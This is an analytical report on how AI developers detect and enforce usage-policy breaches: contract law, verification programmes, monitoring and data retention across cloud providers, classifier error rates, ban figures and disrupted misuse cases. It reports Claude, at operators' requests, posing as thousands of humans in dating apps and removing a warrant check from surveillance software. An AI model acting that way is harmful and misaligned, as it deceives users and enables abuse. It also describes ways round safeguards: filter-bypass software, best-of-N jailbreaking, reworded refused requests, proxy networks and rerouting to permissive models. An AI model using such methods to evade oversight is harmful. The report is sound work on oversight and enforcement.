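Privity may matter in a dispute between two developers. Anthropic reportedly cut off xAI's access to Claude in January 2026. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) describes allegations that xAI then obtained Claude's outputs through personal accounts and Blackbox AI, a coding assistant, and trained Grok on them. If the allegations are true, the account holders had agreed to Anthropic's terms, and Blackbox presumably had too. Anthropic's simplest contract claims would be against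 them, even though xAI benefited, unless an earlier agreement with xAI still applied.

### The lawsuits since December 2024

Henderson and Lemley wrote that no model creator had tried to enforce its terms through monetary penalties or an injunction, despite many obvious violations. A near exception is the lawsuit Microsoft filed on 19 December 2024 against a group of people over the misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models.

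Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants stole paying customers' keys to the service and built software to get round its safety filters, and that some of them generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft asked for damages and an injunction, relying on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trademark law, racketeering law, trespass and interference with contracts. It did not claim breach of contract, although it said that many of the images violated its terms of use.

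Microsoft sued three of the defendants for gaining unauthorized access even though, as far as it could tell, they hadn't generated any forbidden images. The suit therefore tests Microsoft's power to keep out intruders and provides very little evidence about its power to hold a customer to a usage policy.

A judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website used in the scheme, as Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) recorded in January 2025. On 27 February Microsoft filed an amended complaint naming people in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). Microsoft dropped its claims against someone in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. None of the defendants was a paying business customer; they had stolen keys from customers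 who were.

Other disputes are less relevant to whether a court would enforce a usage policy. Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) reports that xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI hired its former employees to get its source code and business plans. Neither company was enforcing a usage policy. Anthropic is in litigation with the US government, a customer that rejected its limits, but it isn't seeking damages for a breach of them.

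In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese AI companies of using networks of fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called this a violation of its terms and urged industry and policymakers to act together. Anthropic did not announce a lawsuit at the time. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, considers a hypothetical case in which a company copied Anthropic's model. It groups the claims Anthropic could bring into copyright, contract, and torts and other statutes.

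Developers sue each other over other matters, so something about these claims must deter them. Anthropic would have had to find and serve defendants in China and then collect from them. Suing is also awkward for a developer because it has trained its own models on other people's websites, sometimes allegedly in breach of their terms, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors. If a court upheld a developer's terms of service, website owners could cite the ruling to support their own "do not train" clauses, and if the developer lost, its competitors could ignore its terms more confidently.

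This better explains the lack of suits over copying than the lack of suits against businesses that skip a human review. When a business skips the review, the developer may never learn of the breach, has little to recover, and would be suing its own customer.

### Why companies may comply anyway

Klyman expected policies to restrain companies more than individuals because companies worry about legal risk. Henderson and Lemley partly agree, arguing that a corporate customer may follow terms it could defeat in court to avoid spending two years and several million dollars on the case. They also cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even if the law wouldn't enforce it.

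This is a good argument, probably the best one, that the policies have some effect. It applies better to a bank with a compliance department than to a small firm under pressure to ship a product. It also depends on customers believing they could be sued, which becomes harder to believe with each year that passes without a suit. A company's lawyers may decide that the real risk is suspension or the loss of an indemnity, and advise it to comply for those reasons instead.

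Legal threats can also deter the wrong people. Henderson and Lemley note that Llama 3.2's policy bans circumventing safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. That ban may deter a university with a legal department from testing the model's safeguards, but it won't deter a criminal group.

They would prefer that legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. Lawmakers answer to the public, whereas a developer writes its policy alone and enforces it when that suits its business. They predicted that developers would enforce their bans on competition long before they enforced their safety rules. Anthropic's public accusations that the Chinese companies copied its model are consistent with that prediction.

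They concede that statutes would leave gaps, because the US Constitution limits what speech the government can prohibit. A private policy can cover some hate speech and disinformation that a law could not. Many of the worst uses, such as generating child sexual abuse material, are already illegal in many places.

### Statutes that rely on private terms

Some legislatures make developers include certain terms in their licences and enforce them. California's AI Transparency Act requires large generative AI providers to put a hidden label in the content their systems produce, so that people can identify it later. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company, by contract, to keep the labelling function. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

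Henderson and Lemley call this a best-effort approach, because nobody can rely on the licence if courts won't enforce it. But the statute itself imposes the duty to stop using the system, so that duty should survive even if the licence is unenforceable. The bigger weakness is that the 96 hours start only when the provider discovers the change, which may never happen if the licensee runs the model on its own machines. Providers also need to check their contracts, since a promise of 30 days to fix a breach before termination conflicts with the 96-hour deadline.

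China's 2023 rules on generative AI rely more directly on private enforcement. According to Klyman, they require providers to warn users who break the law with the service, limit the functions they can use, or suspend them. A provider in China that ignores illegal use may be breaking the law itself.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models' acceptable-use policies for the EU's AI Office and for companies that build the models into their own systems. Klyman points out that the Act doesn't require providers to enforce those policies or to ban any particular use.

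The Act does more through its rules on high-risk systems, which include tools for choosing job applicants. These rules put most duties on the system's provider, but a deployer can become the provider by changing what the system is for. Suppose a software company sells a general office assistant and clearly prohibits customers from turning it into a high-risk system. If a recruitment agency uses it to rank applicants anyway, Article 25 makes the agency the provider of a high-risk system, with the associated testing, documentation and oversight duties.

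The software company would normally have to give the new provider technical information, but it is exempt because it ruled out high-risk uses in advance. Its written limit thus has a legal effect without a lawsuit. The agency owes its new duties under the Act whether or not it ever signed a contract with the company that trained the model.

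## What a developer can see of a customer's use

To enforce its policy, a developer first has to notice that a customer is breaking it. It can learn a little about most customers before giving them access, and more from their traffic afterwards. How much more depends on which company runs the model and what the customer has negotiated.

### Checks before access

Most businesses face few checks. A company can start using Claude through Anthropic's API once it has an account and a way to pay, and OpenAI stopped requiring advance approval for most applications in 2022. Anthropic checks customers more closely if they want a model with looser safeguards.

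Anthropic's most detailed scheme is for computer security. Claude's safeguards block some legitimate security work, such as writing an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. The *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes these blocks for approved applicants, in three tiers.

Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. An individual shows a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Applicants describe their security work and how they will use Claude, and organisations attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

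Red Team Access, which allows customers to develop offensive tools, is only for organisations and normally covers up to 75 people. A penetration-testing firm (one that clients pay to attack their own systems) needs a credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly listed vulnerability. A small firm without one can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report or client reference from the past 12 months. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each application for it with the US government.

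Anthropic sets no specific penalty for a false answer. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and serving outside customers without separate approval is grounds for removal. An applicant it turns down can try again after seven days. An established testing firm that lied would risk tools it needs every day, plus its reputation, but a shell company set up for the purpose would lose very little. (At the top tier, a liar would also be deceiving the US government, which is a riskier thing to do.)

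Anthropic can check some of the applicants' answers. It asks for links to public registries and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. In its developer console, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, so an applicant can't just claim to have turned API keys off. But applicants for the two higher tiers must also attest that they run background checks on staff, and Anthropic mostly has to trust them on that.

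An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page gave reasons for turning organisations down. Anthropic considers whether somebody could divert the capabilities or force the organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria concern an applicant's situation and customers, so even an honest applicant can be turned down.

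The usage policy also mentions a Life Sciences Verification Program, which works on the same principle and has its own eligibility criteria. Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another, so a security firm with Red Team Access is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards.

Regional limits make it harder to identify customers, because a company can be incorporated in one country and controlled from another. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would bar companies controlled from places it doesn't support, such as China, wherever they operate. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such a place. For example, it excludes a Singapore software company whose majority owner is a Cayman Islands holding company that belongs to a Beijing firm, but the software company's Singapore registration number wouldn't necessarily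 reveal the Beijing firm. A company that conceals its owner risks losing its account, and the usage policy forbids getting round a ban with a different account, but Anthropic has to recognise the owner to apply either rule.

### From a classifier to an investigation

Monitoring usually starts with a misuse classifier, an automated filter that scores prompts or outputs for signs of forbidden use. Some classifiers can block an answer before the customer sees it, while others run later on stored traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that a block doesn't by itself mean the customer broke a rule. Classifiers can also block work that the programme allows approved security teams to do.

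Stored logs let the developer look at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Each variation may look like an odd but harmless question, and the attack is obvious only when someone compares them. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be split among accounts, with each doing one routine-looking piece of the work. When someone steals a customer's credentials, the thief's requests may be unremarkable except that they differ from what the customer normally sends.

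A person may then read what the software flagged. At Anthropic, staff can't read retained business conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain circumstances, such as after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Microsoft's reviewers look up individual requests from secured workstations and need a manager's approval each time. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there.

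Investigating a customer's use normally involves asking the customer about it. AWS emails its questions to the address on the account and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply, so a company whose account is registered to a former engineer's email address could lose access to its model before it hears of the problem.

The developer can still have trouble working out which of a customer's users to ask about. In the warfarin example, one software firm serves 40 hospitals, and all their requests arrive under the firm's account. Anthropic suggests that business customers attach a scrambled ID for each end user so that it can pinpoint violations. The IDs are optional, though, so a customer that wants to hide its users' behaviour can leave them out.

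### Who does the monitoring on each route

Anthropic itself monitors use of its API and of some cloud services. According to its *API and data retention*, it processes the data on Claude Platform on AWS, on the version of Claude for Google Cloud that it manages, and on Microsoft Foundry. It keeps all prompts and outputs for at least 30 days for Covered Models, which are currently its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Its policy for other models is less clear, because it says it doesn't retain conversations by default but also calls 30-day retention "standard" and requires customers to request zero retention. On any model, it may keep flagged material for up to two years.

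A developer may still see some of a customer's use when another company hosts the model. InfoQ reported that even when Claude runs on Microsoft's machines, automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's Trust and Safety team. It quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, had refused to use Claude through Microsoft Foundry because Anthropic processes the data and no European data zone was available.

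On Amazon Bedrock, AWS takes over the monitoring of customers' use. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and runs automated detection on it, and AWS staff may read what a classifier flags. AWS doesn't share the stored prompts and outputs with the model's developer or promise to tell the developer about a flag. If a bank using Claude through Bedrock breaks its contract with Anthropic, the evidence is therefore held by AWS.

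This arrangement seems to be recent. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the security research firm Securosis found that Bedrock customers could use it only if they agreed to share their traffic with Anthropic. Anthropic's service terms state that it can't see Bedrock traffic, but they still make an exception for Covered Models, which may reflect the June arrangement. Anthropic also doesn't yet offer its cyber programme to most Bedrock customers, saying that Bedrock doesn't support the human review of flags that the programme requires. This is hard to reconcile with AWS's account unless Anthropic means review by its own staff.

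Google Cloud's logging depends on the model and the customer's contract. For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only when a classifier finds something suspicious, and keeps them for up to 90 days. This applies only to customers on its standard online terms, and those with a negotiated master agreement, presumably the largest, are exempt by default. For a version of Gemini 4 with looser cyber safeguards, Google may log prompts and responses inside the customer's own environment for up to 30 days. By default, its staff can't review the logs of customers with master agreements.

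Google is strictest with certain models from other developers, which it designates "Advanced AI". They include all versions of Fable and Mythos and several of OpenAI's GPT models. Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and both Google and the developer use automated tools to analyse them. Customers must agree to share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic. Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud, so Anthropic presumably analyses it there. Under its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, Google gives 30 days' notice before it adds a generally available feature to this group, so customers who dislike logging have time to switch models.

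What OpenAI can see also depends on who sells the model. On its own API, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can contain prompts, responses and classifier results. When Microsoft sells the same models through Azure, OpenAI can't see the prompts or outputs. Microsoft reviews the traffic with software and, where necessary, human reviewers. Customers that Microsoft approves can turn off storage and human review, though automated review may continue. Microsoft conceded in 2025 that detection may be less accurate for these customers.

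Microsoft gives the same assurance about the other models it designates as sold directly by Azure. If Grok is among them, xAI has a right to enforce its usage policy against Foundry customers but can't see their use, so it would have to learn of a breach from Microsoft or an outsider.

When a company runs its own copy of a model, the developer receives no data on how it is used. The company can install a classifier to detect misuse, but it decides who sees the results. AWS hosts OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, but exempts them from the logging it applies to OpenAI's other models. Developers also cannot see use on some government systems, including those that run Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for US national-security agencies.

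| Route | Who monitors | What they keep | What the developer learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude on Anthropic's API or Foundry | Anthropic | Covered Models: all traffic for at least 30 days. Any model: flagged content for up to 2 years | The flag and, after review, the content |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | Fable 5 and 5.1: all traffic for up to 30 days | No stored content, and no promised notice of a flag |
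| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google and Anthropic | Fable and Mythos: all traffic for up to 30 days | Shared traffic, which is compulsory for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI's own API | OpenAI | Logs for up to 30 days by default | The flag and the logs |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | A sample of flagged traffic, unless the customer has an exemption | No prompts or outputs |
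| OpenAI models on Bedrock (other than gpt-oss) | AWS | Flagged traffic for up to 30 days | No stored content, and no promised notice of a flag |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Google | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, with master-agreement customers exempt | Google is the developer |
| A partner's product | The partner, plus whoever monitors the model underneath | Depends on the partner and the model's route | At most, traffic under the partner's account |
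| The customer's own machines | The customer, if anyone | Whatever the customer chooses | Nothing |

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the developer normally stores no prompts, but it can still run a classifier on each request as it passes through. Anthropic keeps the classifier's results under these arrangements to enforce its usage policy, and it may also keep content that its systems flag.

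Under this arrangement, the developer mostly can't review past requests. If a classifier scores 300 requests as slightly suspicious, but none as suspicious enough to trigger storage, nobody at the developer can read them later to see whether together they amount to an attack.

Anthropic decided in 2026 that this was too great a risk for its strongest models, and made 30-day data retention a condition of using them. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it expected the rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". In August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention and previewed a system it calls Private Safety Processing.

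OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert and can act on them. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

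Anthropic has since made some concessions to its customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme that Anthropic designed with more than 100 companies, including the largest US banks. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses the logs for signs of serious misuse and sends any flags to the customer. The customer's staff review the flags, so no Anthropic employee needs to look.

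Sending flags to the customer should work well when the customer and Anthropic want the same thing. A bank wants to know if a thief has stolen an employee's credentials, and its security team can check with the employee within minutes, which Anthropic couldn't do. The arrangement works badly when the bank itself is breaking the rules, because the bank is reviewing evidence against itself. Anthropic doesn't mention keeping a copy of the flags. OpenAI's design looks better suited to enforcing a policy against a customer, since OpenAI always receives at least the category and severity.

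Until the new scheme is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page says that real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to all their traffic, and that Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. AWS offers the arrangement until 31 December 2026. Organisations with this exemption can also join the cyber programme without retention. Anthropic then relies heavily on having chosen them well, because they face fewer blocks on offensive security work and there is no stored record of what they did.

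### Breaches that leave no trace in the traffic

Some breaches show up fairly clearly in what passes through the model. A request to write ransomware, or to find someone's address from their photograph, contains most of the evidence of the breach. Copying a model by training on its outputs can also show up, as an unusual volume of systematic questions, but the developer needs logs to see the pattern.

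Security work is more ambiguous. Anthropic forbids customers from exploiting a flaw in someone else's system without the owner's permission, but the exploit code is the same either way. The cyber programme asks applicants who authorises each test because the traffic doesn't contain that information.

The rules on high-risk uses mostly govern what happens after the model produces its output, so a customer's traffic usually looks the same whether or not the customer follows them. The developer has just as much trouble seeing whether a customer follows an equipment rule, such as the one requiring an independent limit on a pump's dose.

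The traffic can at least show that a rule applies. A developer that sees a firm sending in thousands of CVs and getting back scores knows that the firm is screening job applicants, and can ask how it reviews the results. Occasionally the traffic may also show that nobody had time to check the results, as when the firm's software has Claude rank 500 applicants and four seconds later requests 450 rejection letters. But a firm that wrote its letters from a template would leave no such evidence, and it could also claim that its scores fall under Anthropic's exclusion for internal analysis.

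### How often a flag is right

Suppose 20 of a developer's 10,000 business customers are breaking a rule, and a classifier flags 90% of the violators and 1% of the other customers. These numbers are illustrative, but a classifier that good would be useful.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 customers, 20 of whom violate its policy, and its monitoring system flags 18 of the violators and 1% of the other 9,980 customers, or about 100. Only about 15% of the 118 flags are right. Compliant customers outnumber violators by 499 to 1, so even a 1% error rate produces more wrong flags than there are violators. To make half the flags right without missing more violators, the developer would have to cut that error rate to about 0.18%.

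A developer that cut off everyone flagged would lose about 100 compliant customers to remove 18 violators. If each compliant customer pays $100,000 a year, the developer would lose about $10 million a year in revenue from them. Losing the model would also damage those customers' products. The cutoffs might also be hard to justify under the developer's contract, since a 15% chance of a violation hardly amounts to the reasonable belief that Anthropic's terms require.

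Developers usually check flags by having a reviewer read the flagged prompts. Suppose 100 compliant customers and 18 violators are flagged, and the reviewer clears 95 of the compliant customers and 2 of the violators. That leaves 16 violators and 5 compliant customers, so about 76% of the remaining flags are correct and a suspension is much easier to defend. Zero data retention can prevent this review, because the reviewer has a score but no text. If customers review their own flags instead, the 100 compliant ones will report a mistake, and the 18 violators probably will too.

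The 1% figure may also be optimistic, because a classifier scores individual requests and a large customer sends many of them. At one false alarm per 100,000 requests, a compliant company that sends a million requests a year would set off about ten a year. If a single flag were grounds for action, the developer would eventually act against nearly every large customer. The developer therefore has to look for repeated or severe flags, which again requires keeping records for a while.

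Blocking one response harms a customer much less than suspending its account, so a developer can reasonably block on weak evidence. An engineer whose request is wrongly blocked can rephrase it or complain. For the most dangerous requests, such as help with a biological weapon, it makes sense to block even if nearly all the blocks are mistaken, but to suspend an account only after someone has examined the case.

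The classifier is far less useful for enforcing the human-review rule. If skipping the review doesn't change a customer's traffic, the classifier flags violators at the same 1% rate as everybody else. It would then flag about 100 customers, with an expected 0.2 violators among them. The developer would do just as well choosing customers at random, so its realistic option is to work out which customers the rule covers and ask them for evidence that they follow it.

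## The record of finding and cutting off violators

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. It is much harder to find out how many of those accounts belonged to businesses, or what the businesses had done. Developers publish totals and describe a few dozen striking cases, but they rarely name a company that lost its access.

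### Bans and appeals

Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, the earliest total. The two totals for 2025 come from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
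| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The periods may not be comparable. In August 2025 Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy. By January 2026 its description also covered breaches of its consumer terms, commercial terms and list of supported regions. If the counting changed along with the wording, part of the increase comes from banning people in China or Russia who never asked Claude for anything harmful. User growth and networks that open accounts in bulk probably explain much of the rest. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason or separate free accounts from business ones.

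Accounts are also an awkward unit for counting violators. One man in Bangladesh who was mass-producing fake news went through 29 accounts, while a bank with thousands of staff using Claude might count as one account.

In early 2026, more than one in ten appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded, compared with about one in thirty during 2025. The 42,000 reversals are only 0.4% of all bans, but that is closer to a minimum error rate than an estimate, because fewer than 4% of banned users appealed. Someone who loses a free account can open another instead of appealing. If the 11% success rate held for all banned users, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That is almost certainly too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The true figure is very uncertain, and Anthropic itself decides the appeals.

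A business would nearly always appeal, because its product depends on the account. Separate figures for businesses would therefore be much better evidence of how often Anthropic gets these decisions right, but it hasn't published any.

### The 832 hacking accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a small part of this total, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Automated safeguards caught some of them and Anthropic's investigators found others. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the non-profit MITRE. Of these accounts, 560 had used Claude to help write malware, but only 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into.

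Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Some of that rise could come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. If Anthropic got better at spotting serious attackers, the share would go up even if the attackers hadn't changed. The sample also isn't random, because the researchers kept only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail. Its 832 accounts equal less than 0.06% of the 1.45 million that Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 alone.

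*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a note from the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic sees misuse only of its own models. The most capable attackers may use open models or another provider to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's data probably understate what they do.

Investigators can't pick out the dangerous accounts by counting the attack techniques each one uses. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues found that a better sign was software the attacker builds around the model so that it can run many stages of an attack without a person.

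### Companies that sold surveillance and influence

The fullest account of individual cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of its models. Anthropic chose the "most notable and novel" cases and warns that they aren't typical, so readers can't calculate rates from them. The cases include several companies.

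In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it traced to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, or to someone working for it. The account gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and had it record where each author seemed to be, which social group they belonged to and whether they supported their government. Most of the people it profiled were in Iran and the Gulf. Anthropic stopped the project at the pilot stage and passed identifying details to groups that track the surveillance industry. Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed the account.

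The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described an S2T surveillance product in February 2023, more than three years before the ban. If S2T had given its own name, a check of that name could have found this reporting.

Anthropic traced another account to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Its network had about 70 fake news sites, which ran articles under the names of invented journalists, and more than 250 fake X accounts to comment on the articles. Anthropic found it during ongoing investigations into influence campaigns, then banned the account and the associated organisation.

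It describes this as an early disruption, which is true in the sense that few real people seem to have read the articles. But the network had already published at least 8,913 of them in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025, its sites posted nearly identical stories within three minutes of each other. If Anthropic acted in December, the earliest month the September report covers, LKM kept its access for at least 11 weeks after those posts.

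BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Its operators used Claude to build tools that managed about a thousand fake accounts on X and sorted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. Claude refused several requests and identified one document as political defamation, but the operators softened the wording and kept building. Anthropic found the account through its internal detections and removed it.

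Outsiders alerted Anthropic in two of the nine influence cases. A group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner reported a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led to a campaign in Kenya. Anthropic had not acted on either operation before the tip. Outsiders mostly see campaigns after publication and could not see S2T's pilot, so there are probably other operations that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has noticed.

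The case that most resembles an ordinary breach of the rules for deployers involved a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 users. The studio told Claude never to admit that it was an AI, although Anthropic's policy requires public chatbots to disclose this.

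The fraud was not visible in any single conversation because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of a normal companion app. Most of the studio's accounts came through Chinese reseller networks, and Anthropic often shuts down such accounts because of how they were opened, regardless of what the conversations contain. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and shared details with Apple, Google and other AI developers.

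None of the cases in the September report involves a company that skipped a human review. This could be because such breaches leave no trace in the traffic or because they are rare. The companies that Anthropic caught were mostly selling the forbidden activity itself, and their prompts contained a lot of incriminating material.

It is also unclear whether any of them had negotiated a contract. Anthropic sometimes writes that it banned an "organization", which sounds like a company but can be an account with one member. One Iranian hacker had 16 organizations, all on free accounts.

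### What happened after the ban

A ban ends a customer's access to the model, but the customer keeps whatever it has already built. A consultant in Mali, who apparently worked for the state intelligence service, used Claude to write the software for a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a warrant check from the part that compiles dossiers on people. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban didn't affect the system, which runs on local models on the service's own machines. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says the company has seen people move to open-source models when its enforcement got in their way.

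Some banned customers also come back. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on a dangerous virus. Investigators followed up and found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a zero-retention service. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified other AI developers and governments.

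The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, its developers were working from personal subscriptions under new identities. The researchers who used the platform kept using Claude through Anthropic partners that offer zero data retention. The operator had also changed the software so that biology questions Claude might refuse went to a more permissive model.

Anthropic handled this case well at the start. The classifier blocked a request, and investigators still followed up on it. But the people whose research worried Anthropic lost very little, because they were customers of a customer and nobody between them and Anthropic was keeping records.

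A developer may also be unsure whether it has found a violation. Anthropic doesn't accuse the scientists in its biology cases of intending harm, and it withheld their names. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Klein told the New York Times that the company didn't know whether the virus research was meant for a weapon, although such work at a military institute was concerning. Anthropic could ban two of the other researchers without determining their intent, because they were in an unsupported region.

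### Copying Claude

The largest numbers in the September report concern distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic objects to companies that do it covertly with Claude. It attributes such campaigns to seven Chinese AI companies since February 2026 and gives counts for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those counts and assume that "May to July" means three full months.

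| Company | Period counted in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

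Together they come to about 190 million exchanges. Each total counts only the exchanges attributed to that company in the period Anthropic chose, so a different period could change the ranking. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic gives no counts for SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, or for MiniMax, which set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such transcripts.

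Anthropic doesn't sell to China, so these companies got access through proxy services that open accounts with false identities and stolen cards or keys. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by Alibaba's operators, they quickly moved their traffic to a second pool.

Spreading requests across many accounts can make a campaign harder to detect. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account, which is a lot for a person. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts. If the accounts did nothing else, each averaged fewer than six requests a day and would have looked like an occasional user.

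Anthropic says that Moonshot's requests came from its own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model but were getting Claude's answers, and that DeepSeek did the same to some of its users. Some of the forwarded material was confidential, including working passwords for a Russian government database. Those users had not agreed to Anthropic's policy and did not know it applied to them.

Anthropic has responded by trying to trace proxy accounts to one organisation and act against them together. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity or lose access, and it has made Claude's reasoning harder to copy. OpenAI has a similar problem. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported on 1 October that OpenAI had disrupted a distillation campaign involving more than 15,000 accounts.

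Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it has published only samples of the evidence, and the accused companies are its competitors. In the same week, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency backed the general charge by accusing Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The Next Web reported that Beijing rejected the agencies' claims.

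Anthropic measures these copying campaigns more carefully than any other violation. That fits Henderson and Lemley's prediction, but copying also takes millions of requests, which makes it easier to count than a skipped review.

### Stolen business keys

Some of the worst misuse happened under the names of innocent customers whose keys had been stolen. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to leak it, took AI keys from companies they broke into. They used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist spread the work over several keys to blend in with the owners' traffic.

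A third group, Russian-speaking criminals, tricked an AI vendor's automated test system into handing over keys to several developers' models. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic says the group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

Anthropic stresses that the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems, not its own. It banned accounts that it connected to ShinyHunters and worked with the victims and the authorities. It doesn't say whether it or the keys' owners noticed the thefts first. Either could have, since Anthropic might see a marketing firm's account start probing networks, and the firm might see an unusual bill. Three weeks is a long time for both to miss the thefts, although misuse could be hard to spot in a busy account.

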